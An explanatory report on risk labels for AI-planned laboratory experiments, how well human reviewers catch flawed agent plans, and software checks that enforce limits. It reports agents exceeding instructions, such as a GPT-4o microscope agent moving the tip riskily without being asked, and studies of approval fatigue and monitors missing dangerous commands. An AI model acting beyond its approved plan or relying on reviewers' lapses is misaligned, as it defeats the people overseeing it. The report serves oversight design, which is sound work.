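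The rule does separate "high" plans from "low" ones, because every "high" plan has an expected loss of at least $10,000 (10% of $100,000) and every "low" plan has less. But a "medium" plan can have almost any expected loss. A 9% chance of losing $10 million is also "medium", with an expected loss of $900,000.

Labels can also lead people to choose the less valuable improvement. Cutting the second plan's 12% chance to 9% saves $30 on average and changes its label from "medium" to "low", whereas cutting the first plan's 9% chance to 1% saves $7,200 and leaves its label unchanged. People seem to respond to such boundaries. Researchers at Cambridge's Winton Centre found that coloured risk charts biased people's decisions towards moving a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. An AI planner told to produce low-risk plans might also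 favour changes that move a plan into a lower category.

Official scales can also rank the greater risk lower. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes two fuel leaks rated under a US military safety standard. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated "medium" and the second "high". Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

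### Cox's results on risk matrices

The laboratory's rule is a small risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity with a label or colour in each cell. Organisations use such grids to assess risks ranging from highway construction to terrorism. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix may clearly and correctly rank less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can't rank two hazards that have the same label, and a hazard with a lower label may be the larger risk.

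Better thresholds cannot fully solve this problem. A 2% chance of losing $50,000 and a 20% chance of losing $5,000 both have an expected loss of $1,000. On a graph of probability against loss, all the points with that expected loss form a curve, but the boundaries between cells are horizontal and vertical lines, so they cannot match it.

Cox therefore asked what a matrix could still get right. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three requirements:

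- Every risk in a red (top) cell is larger than every risk in a green (bottom) cell.
- A small rise in both probability and loss never moves a risk straight from green to red.
- Equal risks get the same colour, as far as a grid allows, at the red and green extremes.

The laboratory's rule meets the first requirement but not the second. Under this rule, a 9.9% chance of losing $99,000 is "low" risk, and a 10% chance of losing $100,000 is "high" risk.

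For a grid of three rows and three columns, only one colouring meets all three requirements. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow. If the rows divide the probability scale equally, a 30% chance of the worst loss falls in the bottom row and is green. Few laboratories would want to call a 30% chance of a fatal explosion low risk. They could avoid this by making the bottom row much narrower or dropping a requirement, but a reviewer who sees only the label would not know which they had done.

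Risk matrices can do worse than random choice when more probable hazards tend to be less severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's construction, in which probability falls in a straight line as severity rises. Suppose losses run up to $100,000, the thresholds are 50% and $50,000, and each hazard's probability is 75% minus one percentage point for every $1,000 of loss.

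| Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $5,000 | $3,500 | Medium |
| 40% | $35,000 | $14,000 | Low |
| 10% | $65,000 | $6,500 | Medium |

Every "low" hazard on this line has an expected loss above $12,500, and every "medium" hazard has an expected loss of $12,500 or less. Anyone who used the labels to decide whether a "low" or a "medium" hazard was worse would be wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

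Some correlation of this kind is likely in laboratories, since spilled samples are common and explosions are rare, but an exact straight line is a special case. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The correlation was strongly negative, at −0.81, but the matrix still separated low from medium risks correctly. The reversal appeared only after they added four invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. The matrix did lose detail, since the largest risk in the "low" category was about 1,000 times the smallest. They concluded that users should keep risk matrices to inform decisions but not let them drive decisions.

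### Scores that depend on how someone draws the grid

Many organisations also give each row and column a number and multiply the two to rank the hazards. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined this practice in 30 oil and gas papers that promoted risk matrices (reported in JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, 2014). In 25 papers a higher score meant a worse risk, and in the other five a lower score did. The direction of the scale can change how the hazards rank.

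For example, suppose hazard A scores 5 out of 5 for probability and 1 for severity, and hazard B scores 2 and 3. The products are 5 and 6, so B ranks as worse. If the laboratory numbers the same categories in the opposite direction, A scores 1 and 5 and B scores 4 and 3. The products are now 5 and 12, and because low scores are bad, A ranks as worse even though neither hazard has changed.

Thomas and colleagues also moved the boundaries between categories and found that a small change could reorder the priorities under most of the scoring schemes. A top category can also hide enormous differences. One that starts at $20 million gives a loss of that size the same label as a loss of $50 billion. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions. That is a poor record for a method that several industry standards recommend, though it doesn't show that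 the matrices do harm.

### Thirty low-risk steps

Labels for single steps do not add up to a label for the plan. Suppose a plan has 30 steps, each of which fails 2% of the time, and any failure ruins $20,000 worth of samples. By the laboratory's rule, every step is "low". If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one step fails is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

The plan fails about 45% of the time, with an expected loss of about $9,100. A planner that gave the whole plan the highest risk label of any step would still label it "low". The plan's chance of failure would stay below 10% only if each step failed no more than about 0.35% of the time.

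How often the plan fails depends on whether the failures are independent. If a single fault, such as a power cut, caused all of them, the plan would fail only 2% of the time. The labels alone don't show whether failures share a cause. An international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote acknowledges this limit, stating that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one.

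Splitting the possible outcomes of one event into severity categories can hide risk in the same way. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives an example from weather forecasting. One forecast has a 9% chance of moderate weather, 9% of severe and 9% of extreme. Another has an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. If a warning requires at least a 10% chance in a single category, only the second forecast triggers one, although the first has a 27% chance of at least moderate weather.

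Their solution uses overlapping categories: moderate or worse, severe or worse, and extreme. The forecaster estimates the chance of each, and the highest resulting warning level applies. A laboratory could similarly estimate the chance of losing at least $1,000, at least $10,000 and at least $100,000. This would fix the splitting problem, but Cox's geometric limit would remain because the result would still be a grid.

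### What readers take the words to mean

Reviewers may also disagree about what a label means. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and estimate what probability the IPCC meant. The IPCC defines "very likely" as more than 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers took it to mean less than 70%.

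Giving some volunteers access to the IPCC's table of definitions helped only a little. Printing the numerical range beside each term helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The median reading of "very unlikely", officially under 10%, fell from 33% to 17%. Some of the confusion probably came from the test sentences, since several combined "unlikely" with "not". But *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, in which readers again placed the terms too close to 50%. If reviewers do the same, they will overestimate the chance of rare accidents and underestimate the chance of likely failures.

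Chemists reading about a familiar assay may interpret risk words more accurately than the public does when reading about the climate, but medical risk words cause similar trouble. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that pooled estimates from several studies, "rare" meant a 10% risk on average. A safety officer who writes that an explosion is "rare" probably means something far less likely.

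"High risk" is even vaguer. In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, members of the public were asked what chance of cancer they would consider high. Their answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%, and more than half were unclear about why they had picked their number. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* reports that comparable tools for assessing sexual offenders do not necessarily put the same person in the same risk category, and that professionals may interpret "high risk" very differently. Two AI planners with different unstated thresholds could likewise give the same experiment different labels.

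### Different plans with the same label

Even if everyone agrees on the thresholds, a single label combines facts that could change a reviewer's decision if shown separately. In each row of this invented table, both plans have an estimated 5% chance of going wrong and would probably be labelled "low" under the laboratory's rule.

| What the label omits | One plan | Another plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what suffers the harm | A technician gets a minor burn | The laboratory wastes a plate of reagents |
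| Whether anyone can undo it | The run has to start again tomorrow | The run destroys the only sample |
| How uncertain the estimate is | 50 failures in 1,000 past runs | 1 failure in 20 past runs |
| Which step causes it | The first, after ten minutes | The last, after three weeks |

The burn is the hardest to fit into the rule, because someone must either price it or leave it out. Both choices are questionable, especially if the person who approves the plan is not the person at the bench.

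Both failure records give an estimate of 5%, but the estimate from 20 runs is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 4% to 7% with 1,000 runs and about 0.1% to 25% with 20, so the second plan's true failure rate could easily be above the 10% threshold.

Naming the step that causes the risk may be the most useful addition, because it helps a reviewer improve the plan. If the last step is the risky one, the reviewer can ask to have it tested on spare material before anyone spends three weeks on the earlier steps.

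### The case for labels

Labels are quick to read, and a laboratory with many plans needs some way to decide which to review first. Julian Talbot (2018) acknowledges the limits of risk matrices but argues that they can be very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data. Vatanpour and colleagues add that building a matrix can get staff talking about what might go wrong. Oil IT's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the case against matrices, practitioners replied that they were good communication tools despite their flaws, and Bratvold asked why simplicity should be the goal.

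Experiments partly support the practitioners. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, randomly assigned 2,699 British adults to read about flood risks in different formats. In the first of two experiments, people with a standard matrix were not significantly better at comparing risks than people with a short paragraph of text. In the second, matrices had a small advantage overall on the test.

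The numbers on the scales mattered much more. Each category represented a risk five times as large as the one before. Labelling the categories 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average score on risk comparisons from 7.6 to 10.4 out of 18. A planner that uses coarse categories could therefore make them easier to compare by showing how much the risk differs between them.

Exact numbers can mislead too. If a language model guesses that a new reaction has a 3.7% chance of failing, the decimal place suggests a measurement that nobody made. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, notes that even unbiased numerical estimates can appear more scientific and exact than the evidence warrants. The label "low" avoids this false precision, but the reader still can't tell that the estimate is a guess. Budescu recommends keeping the words and always adding a numerical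 range, which can be narrower when the evidence is good. A plan card could show "low (1–8% chance of losing the samples)", or "unknown" when there is no basis for a range.

A label is enough when its thresholds are public and it triggers a fixed rule. Suppose a laboratory defines "medium" as at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury over the whole plan, and sends every such plan to its safety officer. The plan goes to the same person whether the chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50, so the software can forward it using only the label. The safety officer will still need the number, the hazard and the step that causes it. With separate labels for injury, equipment damage and lost samples, the software could send each plan to the person who knows most about that kind of harm.

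Publishing thresholds also lets people test the labels, which they can't do if "low" has no definition. If "low" means less than a 10% chance of failure, but a fifth of several hundred plans labeled "low" fail, the planner is underestimating the risk. Taggart and Wilke provide scoring rules for such tests, which give forecasters the best expected score when they report the categories that match their real estimates.

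Choosing between plans requires more than a risk label. In the enzyme example, Plans A and B were both labeled "low" risk, but the chemist thought Plan A was twice as likely to fail.

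## Do human reviewers catch bad plans?

People who review AI-written plans catch some of the flaws and miss many, often while confident that they have checked enough. The most direct laboratory evidence comes from a small study with a single expert. Larger studies cover everyday errands, code and typed commands. They don't show how often reviewers catch flaws in laboratory plans, but the faults people missed were often similar, with one detail wrong or missing in work that otherwise made sense.

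### One expert and a laboratory robot

In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) tested PNNL's agent for the robot Big Kahuna by comparing its plans with correct protocols they had written for five experiments. The simplest was a set of eight calibration samples, which took six steps. The others were a set of battery electrolytes, a reaction with three strengths of ammonia, a 21-step synthesis using two plates of vials, and a similar synthesis stopped at six different times. The team scored each plan on whether it had the right steps and whether each vial would end up with the right amounts.

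The agent worked in three modes. In the first, no person took part, and a script answered every question the agent asked by telling it to use its best judgement. In the second, three data scientists and software engineers answered the questions. In the third, a systems engineer who knew the robot well answered them and also corrected any mistakes.

The expert improved both scores in most of the experiments but still missed several errors. In the ammonia experiment, AutoLabs left out the stirring speed commands. In the two-plate synthesis, it assigned caps and stirring speeds to the wrong plates. In the timed experiment, it set a stirring speed of zero and added an unnecessary delay. The robot would still produce data from an unstirred plate, and a chemist might then blame the reagents for a poor yield.

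The expert did catch errors in the chemistry. When AutoLabs didn't account for the liquids' densities, the expert had it recalculate every volume, and when it didn't add a solid first, the expert had it change the order. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that a reviewer concentrating on the chemicals can easily overlook stirring and capping. The stirring error was also harder to spot because the commands were missing, like the beaker in the EOS plan.

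The paper lists an unnecessary delay among the errors the expert missed, but elsewhere it says that AutoLabs removed an unintended delay at the expert's request because it made the timers useless. These may be two different delays.

The non-experts' plans were less accurate than the fully automated ones on the simple and moderately difficult experiments. This suggests that an unclear answer from a person can be worse than the agent's own guess. It doesn't show that non-experts are bad reviewers, because they were told to answer the agent's questions and not to correct its mistakes.

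The published version of *AutoLabs* acknowledges that the study is too small to show how well experts review plans in general. The expert may also have helped develop the system, since PNNL describes one of the paper's authors as a systems engineer who operates and programs Big Kahuna. The paper doesn't report how many errors the expert had a chance to catch, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from it. The agent ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

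### Trusting flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a larger experiment, tested whether people can tell a flawed plan from a sound one. It gave 248 people six simulated errands and an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote a step-by-step plan for each errand and then carried it out. Three of the six initial plans had flaws. In a 2×2 design, some people could edit the plan, some could control its execution, some could do both and some neither.

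Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan that experts gave the top rating or distrusted any other plan. This is a looser meaning of "calibrated" than the one used for probabilities. Calibrated trust averaged about 50% in all four groups. Someone who trusted every initial plan without reading it would also have scored 50%.

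The third column of the table combines the two groups that could not edit the plans. The last two columns compare people who could do neither with people who could do both.

| Errand | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, full involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
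| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, these people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. The flawed credit-card plan usually worked anyway, so trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. The flawed currency plan never worked, because it put both trades in one step and the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always skipped a trade. A tutorial had explained the one-action limit to everyone beforehand.

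Editing slightly improved the currency plan, but it lowered the average quality of all three correct plans. In the alarm task, it also significantly reduced the share of correct results. Controlling execution helped most clearly in the Japan task, where the plan was sound but the assistant often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Neither kind of involvement significantly improved calibrated trust or overall accuracy, and people who were involved reported higher mental load.

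The participants were crowd workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and the plans involved no real money or bookings. A chemist reviewing a plan for irreplaceable samples has more to lose and knows more about the subject. The study also used an old model, which limits what it can show about how often plans are flawed. The model's age matters less to the finding about trust, because He and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to plausible-looking plans, which newer models also write.

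### Checking without finding the fault

Reviewers can miss a fault even when they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly faulty in two, and in the other two had a silent defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They corrected 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

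In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the compulsory check, but in many of those they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of those cases and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

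One defect made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would not expose the fault, but one with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, a chemist could recalculate the volume in every vial, find no errors, and not notice that the plan omits stirring.

Confidence gave little warning of missed defects, since people who missed one still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Catch rates for silent defects rose with experience, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes instead of 5.8), but some of that time presumably went into fixing it.

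The overall catch rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. People caught 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. The rate also depends on what reviewers expect. Participants completed two rounds of three tasks, and after they saw how their first-round solutions had done, the catch rate rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were more likely to reveal the defect in the second round, though they did not check more often.

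### What approval rates show

Few organisations publish data on how often people approve agents' requests, but Anthropic does for Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

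A high approval rate alone does not show that reviewers are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 30 and approves 97% of the requests. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches, on average, only about one of the 30 harmful ones (3%).

The rejection rate for plans is just as hard to interpret. A programmer may reject a sound plan because the request was unclear or another approach seems better, and then ask for a new version. Scientists in a laboratory might reject 39% of plans because they are excellent reviewers, because the planner is poor, or because they like to revise their ideas.

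Fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less oversight either. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, in which experienced users were more likely to let the agent work without approving each step but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have spent less attention on routine approvals and more on moments when something looked wrong. This approach works better in software than in a laboratory, where an interruption may come after the robot has used the sample.

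Anthropic paid for a study with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making automatic review the default in its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage. Both are reasons to be cautious about the exact figure, but a catch rate this low for an obvious danger is hard to dismiss. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

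The human and automatic reviewers also tended to miss the same commands. The automatic reviewer missed 116, and the human reviewers caught six of those, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% with the automatic reviewer alone to 89.6%. A laboratory that adds a human reviewer after a software check should therefore not assume that the person will catch what the software misses.

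### Why reviewers miss faults

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from observing people use a web-browsing agent. One person, who had asked for extra items with a pizza, believed the agent's log when it listed three items in the cart, although the browser on the same screen showed only two. In a later test, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

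Some of this behaviour is sensible, because nobody can check every line of an agent's work and still save time by using it. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked less when a task was unimportant or the agent had done well before. Reviewers go wrong when they treat a tidy plan or a passed check as better evidence than it is.

A number on the screen can also bias a reviewer's own estimate, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale gave professional estate agents different asking prices for the same house and had them inspect it and estimate its value. Agents who saw a higher price gave higher valuations, so experience does not remove the effect. A chemist who would have expected a purification to take three days may settle on two after reading "one day" on a plan card.

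Attention also falls as approvals accumulate, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". Its testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

Tiredness may not be the main reason reviewers miss problems. After fifty harmless prompts in a row, a reviewer also has reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and a rest would not change that. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people did better in the second half of the session, after they had seen some results. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people,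 but it suggests that a single success can make a reviewer less careful.

Rare faults are harder to find, even when people are looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. People seem to give up sooner when they rarely find anything.

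Reading a protocol is different from searching an image, and nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with laboratory plans. If the effect carries over, reviewers may do worse in practice than in the studies of plans and code, where flaws were common. Half the initial plans in He and colleagues' experiment were flawed, as was two-thirds of the code in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. A scientist who reviews five plans a week would see about five flawed plans a year if 2% were flawed.

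A better planner could therefore lower the reviewer's catch rate. Suppose the share of flawed plans falls from 10% to 1%, and the catch rate falls from 60% to 30% as a result. Out of 1,000 plans, 7 flawed ones would get through instead of 40. The laboratory would be much safer, but the reviewer would contribute less to that safety, catching 3 flawed plans instead of 60.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies across research on human oversight. Real reviewers may take more care because they own the samples or will be standing beside the robot. They may also be busy with other work, a condition that laboratory studies of attention rarely reproduce.

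### When a reviewer helps

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues overstate this result by describing the combination as worse than either alone.) The combination tended to do better than both when people were better than the AI system at the task, and worse than the AI system when the AI system was better. Approving a plan is a decision, and combinations did worse on decisions than on creating content.

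The laboratory and errand studies fit this pattern fairly well. The engineer who knew Big Kahuna improved AutoLabs's plans, while crowd workers made correct plans worse by editing them. This suggests that reviewers help most with the parts of a plan they understand better than the planner does. For example, a chemist may know that a reagent has been on the shelf too long but be no better than software at checking 96 volumes.

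The average result is not enough to decide whether a laboratory should have an approval gate. A reviewer who can only approve or reject cannot introduce an error into a good plan, although rejecting it wastes time. The pooled experiments also mostly measured task performance, whereas some mistakes at a gate can do far more harm than others, so rejecting twenty good assays may be justified if it prevents one explosion.

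Even a modest catch rate has some value. If 10 of 100 plans are flawed and a reviewer stops four of them without rejecting any good ones, the share of flawed plans among those that run falls from 10% to about 6%. That reduction is worth a few minutes of review per plan if failures are expensive, but six of the ten flawed plans still run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while the agents act. In a laboratory, such supervision can add to the review before the run but cannot replace it.

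### Does a displayed estimate make reviewers more careful?

No published study appears to have tested whether showing time, cost or risk estimates changes how carefully people review experiment plans. Reviewers may look more closely at a dangerous step if it carries a warning, but skip it if it is labeled low-risk.

Some of the closest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who designed a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the ordinary display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A clearer plan card could likewise save reviewers time and make them more confident without stopping more bad plans.

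In an earlier test, also with 12 people, the team compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that reviewers may miss more errors when a planning system shows them a task graph, a kind of flowchart.

Perceived risk may affect trust. In the errand experiment, people who saw a task as riskier tended to trust its plan less. The correlation was moderate (−0.29), and it does not show that adding a risk label would lower trust. Most people still trusted the flawed plans, even though all three were for errands that pilot participants had considered relatively risky.

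If labels do direct reviewers' attention, their value depends on how accurate they are. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are flawed and a reviewer who sees no labels catches four. With labels, the reviewer studies the plans marked "high risk" and catches 60% of the flawed ones, but skims those marked "low risk" and catches only 10%. If the planner labels eight of the flawed plans "high risk", the reviewer catches five on average. If it labels only five of them "high risk", the reviewer catches an average of 3.5, fewer than without labels. With these invented figures, the labels help only if the planner marks more than six of the ten flawed plans "high risk".

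## What can go wrong after approval, and what can software enforce?

An experiment may differ from the plan that the reviewer approved. The agent may do something that was not in the plan, a robot may fail to complete a step and report no error, or a person may ignore a limit. Software can prevent some of these deviations, but each check guarantees only certain properties of the plan or the run, and only under certain assumptions.

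### Agents that exceed their instructions

*Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 100 tasks using a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. Each agent tried every task three times. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, failed in 29% of attempts, mostly because it wrote faulty code.

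In 5.7% of attempts, GPT-4o did not follow its instructions. Once, when asked only to change the cantilever, it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. Another time, when asked to take an image and calculate the friction, it also did things nobody had requested. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the agent may be acting from memory. The final result was sometimes still correct, and in those cases a scientist who looked only at the result would not have noticed the problem.

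All four models date from 2024, and newer ones probably follow instructions better. The Toronto agent stayed within its limits, but a single campaign can't show how often such departures happen.

As a safeguard, Mandal and colleagues withheld the documentation for operations that could seriously damage the microscope, such as factory calibration and laser alignment. This would not have prevented the risky tip movements, because they classed tip control as a general operation. They decided against having a person review risky actions because waiting for answers would slow the system down.

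Moving the tip is a normal microscope operation, so a list of permitted commands would have to include it. The move was wrong only because it was not part of the task. To catch it, a check has to compare each action with the approved plan.

Le Cong, a Stanford researcher and co-founder of the laboratory-AI project LabOS, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that scientists should add a sentence to an AI system's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." The rule is sensible, but it works only if the agent follows its instructions, and sleepwalking is a failure to follow them. A separate program would have to compare the agent's actions with the protocol.

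That program would also need a definition of "explicitly stated". In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, a single instruction to wash a plate four times becomes 34 robot commands, none of which appear in the written protocol. Requiring a person to approve all 34 would make the rule unusable. Fixed rules generate the commands in that system, so the same structured step always produces the same 34. A program could allow those commands and send any others to a person for approval. The plan can also list permitted responses to problems in advance, as the PACE-SIMS plan did.

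### When the record and the laboratory disagree

Even an agent that follows the plan exactly can produce a different experiment from the one approved. The Opentrons OT-2, the liquid-handling robot that AEGIS checks, has no sensor to detect whether it has drawn up liquid. If a tip is missing or contains an air bubble, the robot still makes all the planned movements and logs no error. The log records commands, so it may not match what is in the wells. Robots costing $100,000 to $300,000 can detect such failures by measuring the pressure in each tip.

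More sensors help, but they may not distinguish every state that matters. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), language-model agents successfully conditioned the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope (restored it until it gave good images). But reasonable actions did not always have the intended effect, and different physical states could give the same readings. The agents detected that something was abnormal but could not identify the cause. People could inspect and handle the instrument directly, and the experiments needed human input mainly when such unexpected conditions arose.

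If two states give identical readings, even a better language model cannot reliably tell them apart from those readings alone. The laboratory needs another measurement or someone to go and look.

### A limit that existed only in conversation

People depart from plans too. Before the 2010 explosion at Texas Tech, students made about 100 times the limit their professors had set. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, they wanted a single batch large enough for all their tests. They had found that small amounts of the compound did not explode when wet with water or hexane, and they assumed a larger amount would behave the same way.

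The students changed the plan for a practical reason and mistakenly reasoned that the change was safe. A written limit might have made them ask first, but it would not have stopped them from making the compound. A locked dispenser might have stopped them by not releasing enough of the ingredients. Its software would need to calculate how much of the explosive product the ingredients could yield, because the limit applied to the product.

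### Estimates and enforced limits

A risk estimate describes how likely a run is to cross a limit, but it doesn't stop the run from crossing it. Suppose a planner estimates a 1% chance that a reaction will exceed 80 °C. A cutoff that switches off the heater in time would keep the reaction below 80 °C even if the estimate were badly wrong.

The cutoff's guarantee holds only if the thermometer is accurate, the code works, someone entered the right temperature, and switching off the heater is enough to stop the temperature from rising. A laboratory still has to estimate the chance that one of these conditions fails.

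If the cutoff fails one time in 1,000, and its failures are independent of whatever causes the overheating, the chance of exceeding 80 °C falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per run. But if most overheating happens because the thermometer reads too low, a cutoff that uses the same thermometer will not trigger, and the risk will stay close to 1 in 100. In that case, adding a second thermometer would reduce the risk much more than improving the code.

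Even when the limit holds, the experiment can fail, since cutting off the heater may protect the building but ruin the sample.

### Checking the whole plan before it runs

Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) propose in *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* that nothing should run until software has validated the complete workflow, an approach they call schema-gated orchestration. Many AI tools already check each request against a schema, like the one GPT-5's plate designs had to pass, but these checks can miss errors that involve more than one step. In one example, the first step loads a dataset, the second trains a model on certain columns, and the third uses the model to design a material. Each request can be valid even if the dataset lacks those columns. Validating all the steps together would reveal the problem before any of them ran.

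A workflow that passes validation has no circular dependencies, each step produces the type of data the next one needs, the settings are complete and within their allowed ranges, and the tools are available. This assumes the schemas are correct and the agent has no other way to run anything. Strickland and colleagues stress the second condition because many systems use schemas to describe their tools but still allow unvalidated actions.

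The proposal is based on interviews with 18 experts from ten industrial research stakeholders, in fields such as food, packaging and specialty chemicals. The experts wanted to describe goals in ordinary language but needed the resulting calculations to be repeatable. Several said they would check results by hand at first, then check less once a system had behaved consistently. Intellegens, the company that employs most of the paper's authors, recruited the experts through its customer relationships, so they may be more comfortable with such software than other scientists are.

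The design is for computational work, and Strickland and colleagues have not yet tested a deployed version. They acknowledge that a schema cannot ensure that an analysis is scientifically appropriate. A schema-gated system also cannot run anything outside its list of tools, which is most likely to be a problem in new areas of research. Scientists whose experiments need other tools may be tempted to bypass the gate.

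*BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies compulsory checks to laboratory instruments. A language model drafts an experiment, reviews the science and writes the code. A rule engine then compares every operation with a registry of physical limits for 22 instruments. The whole process runs inside a finite state machine, like the one in PACE-SIMS. If the code breaks a limit, the state machine blocks it and returns it for correction.

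According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, the chance of an unsafe action is then approximately zero, assuming the registry covers all the physical constraints and the software matches each name in the plan to the right device. They add that the system aborts when it encounters a risk outside the registry. That could work for an unlisted device, but probably not for a missing limit on a listed one, because the rule engine accepts any operation that passes every listed check.

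In simulated tests, BioProAgent's code scored 95.6% for compliance with physical limits, compared with 21.0% for a standard agent using the same language model and tools. The standard agent could have consulted the rule engine but often didn't, which is a good argument for making checks compulsory.

However, the same language model scored 99.6% when asked for the code directly, without an agent. It did so by writing simple, cautious code that set only 28.7% of the parameters correctly. BioProAgent did better but still set only 61.0% correctly. Code can therefore respect nearly every physical limit and still run the wrong experiment.

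BioProAgent also corrected 90% of the plans where the researchers had inserted physical violations, while the other agents corrected none. The standard was lenient, since a plan counted as corrected if its compliance score exceeded 0.8, and the faulty plans already averaged 0.782. After correction, the average was 0.925.

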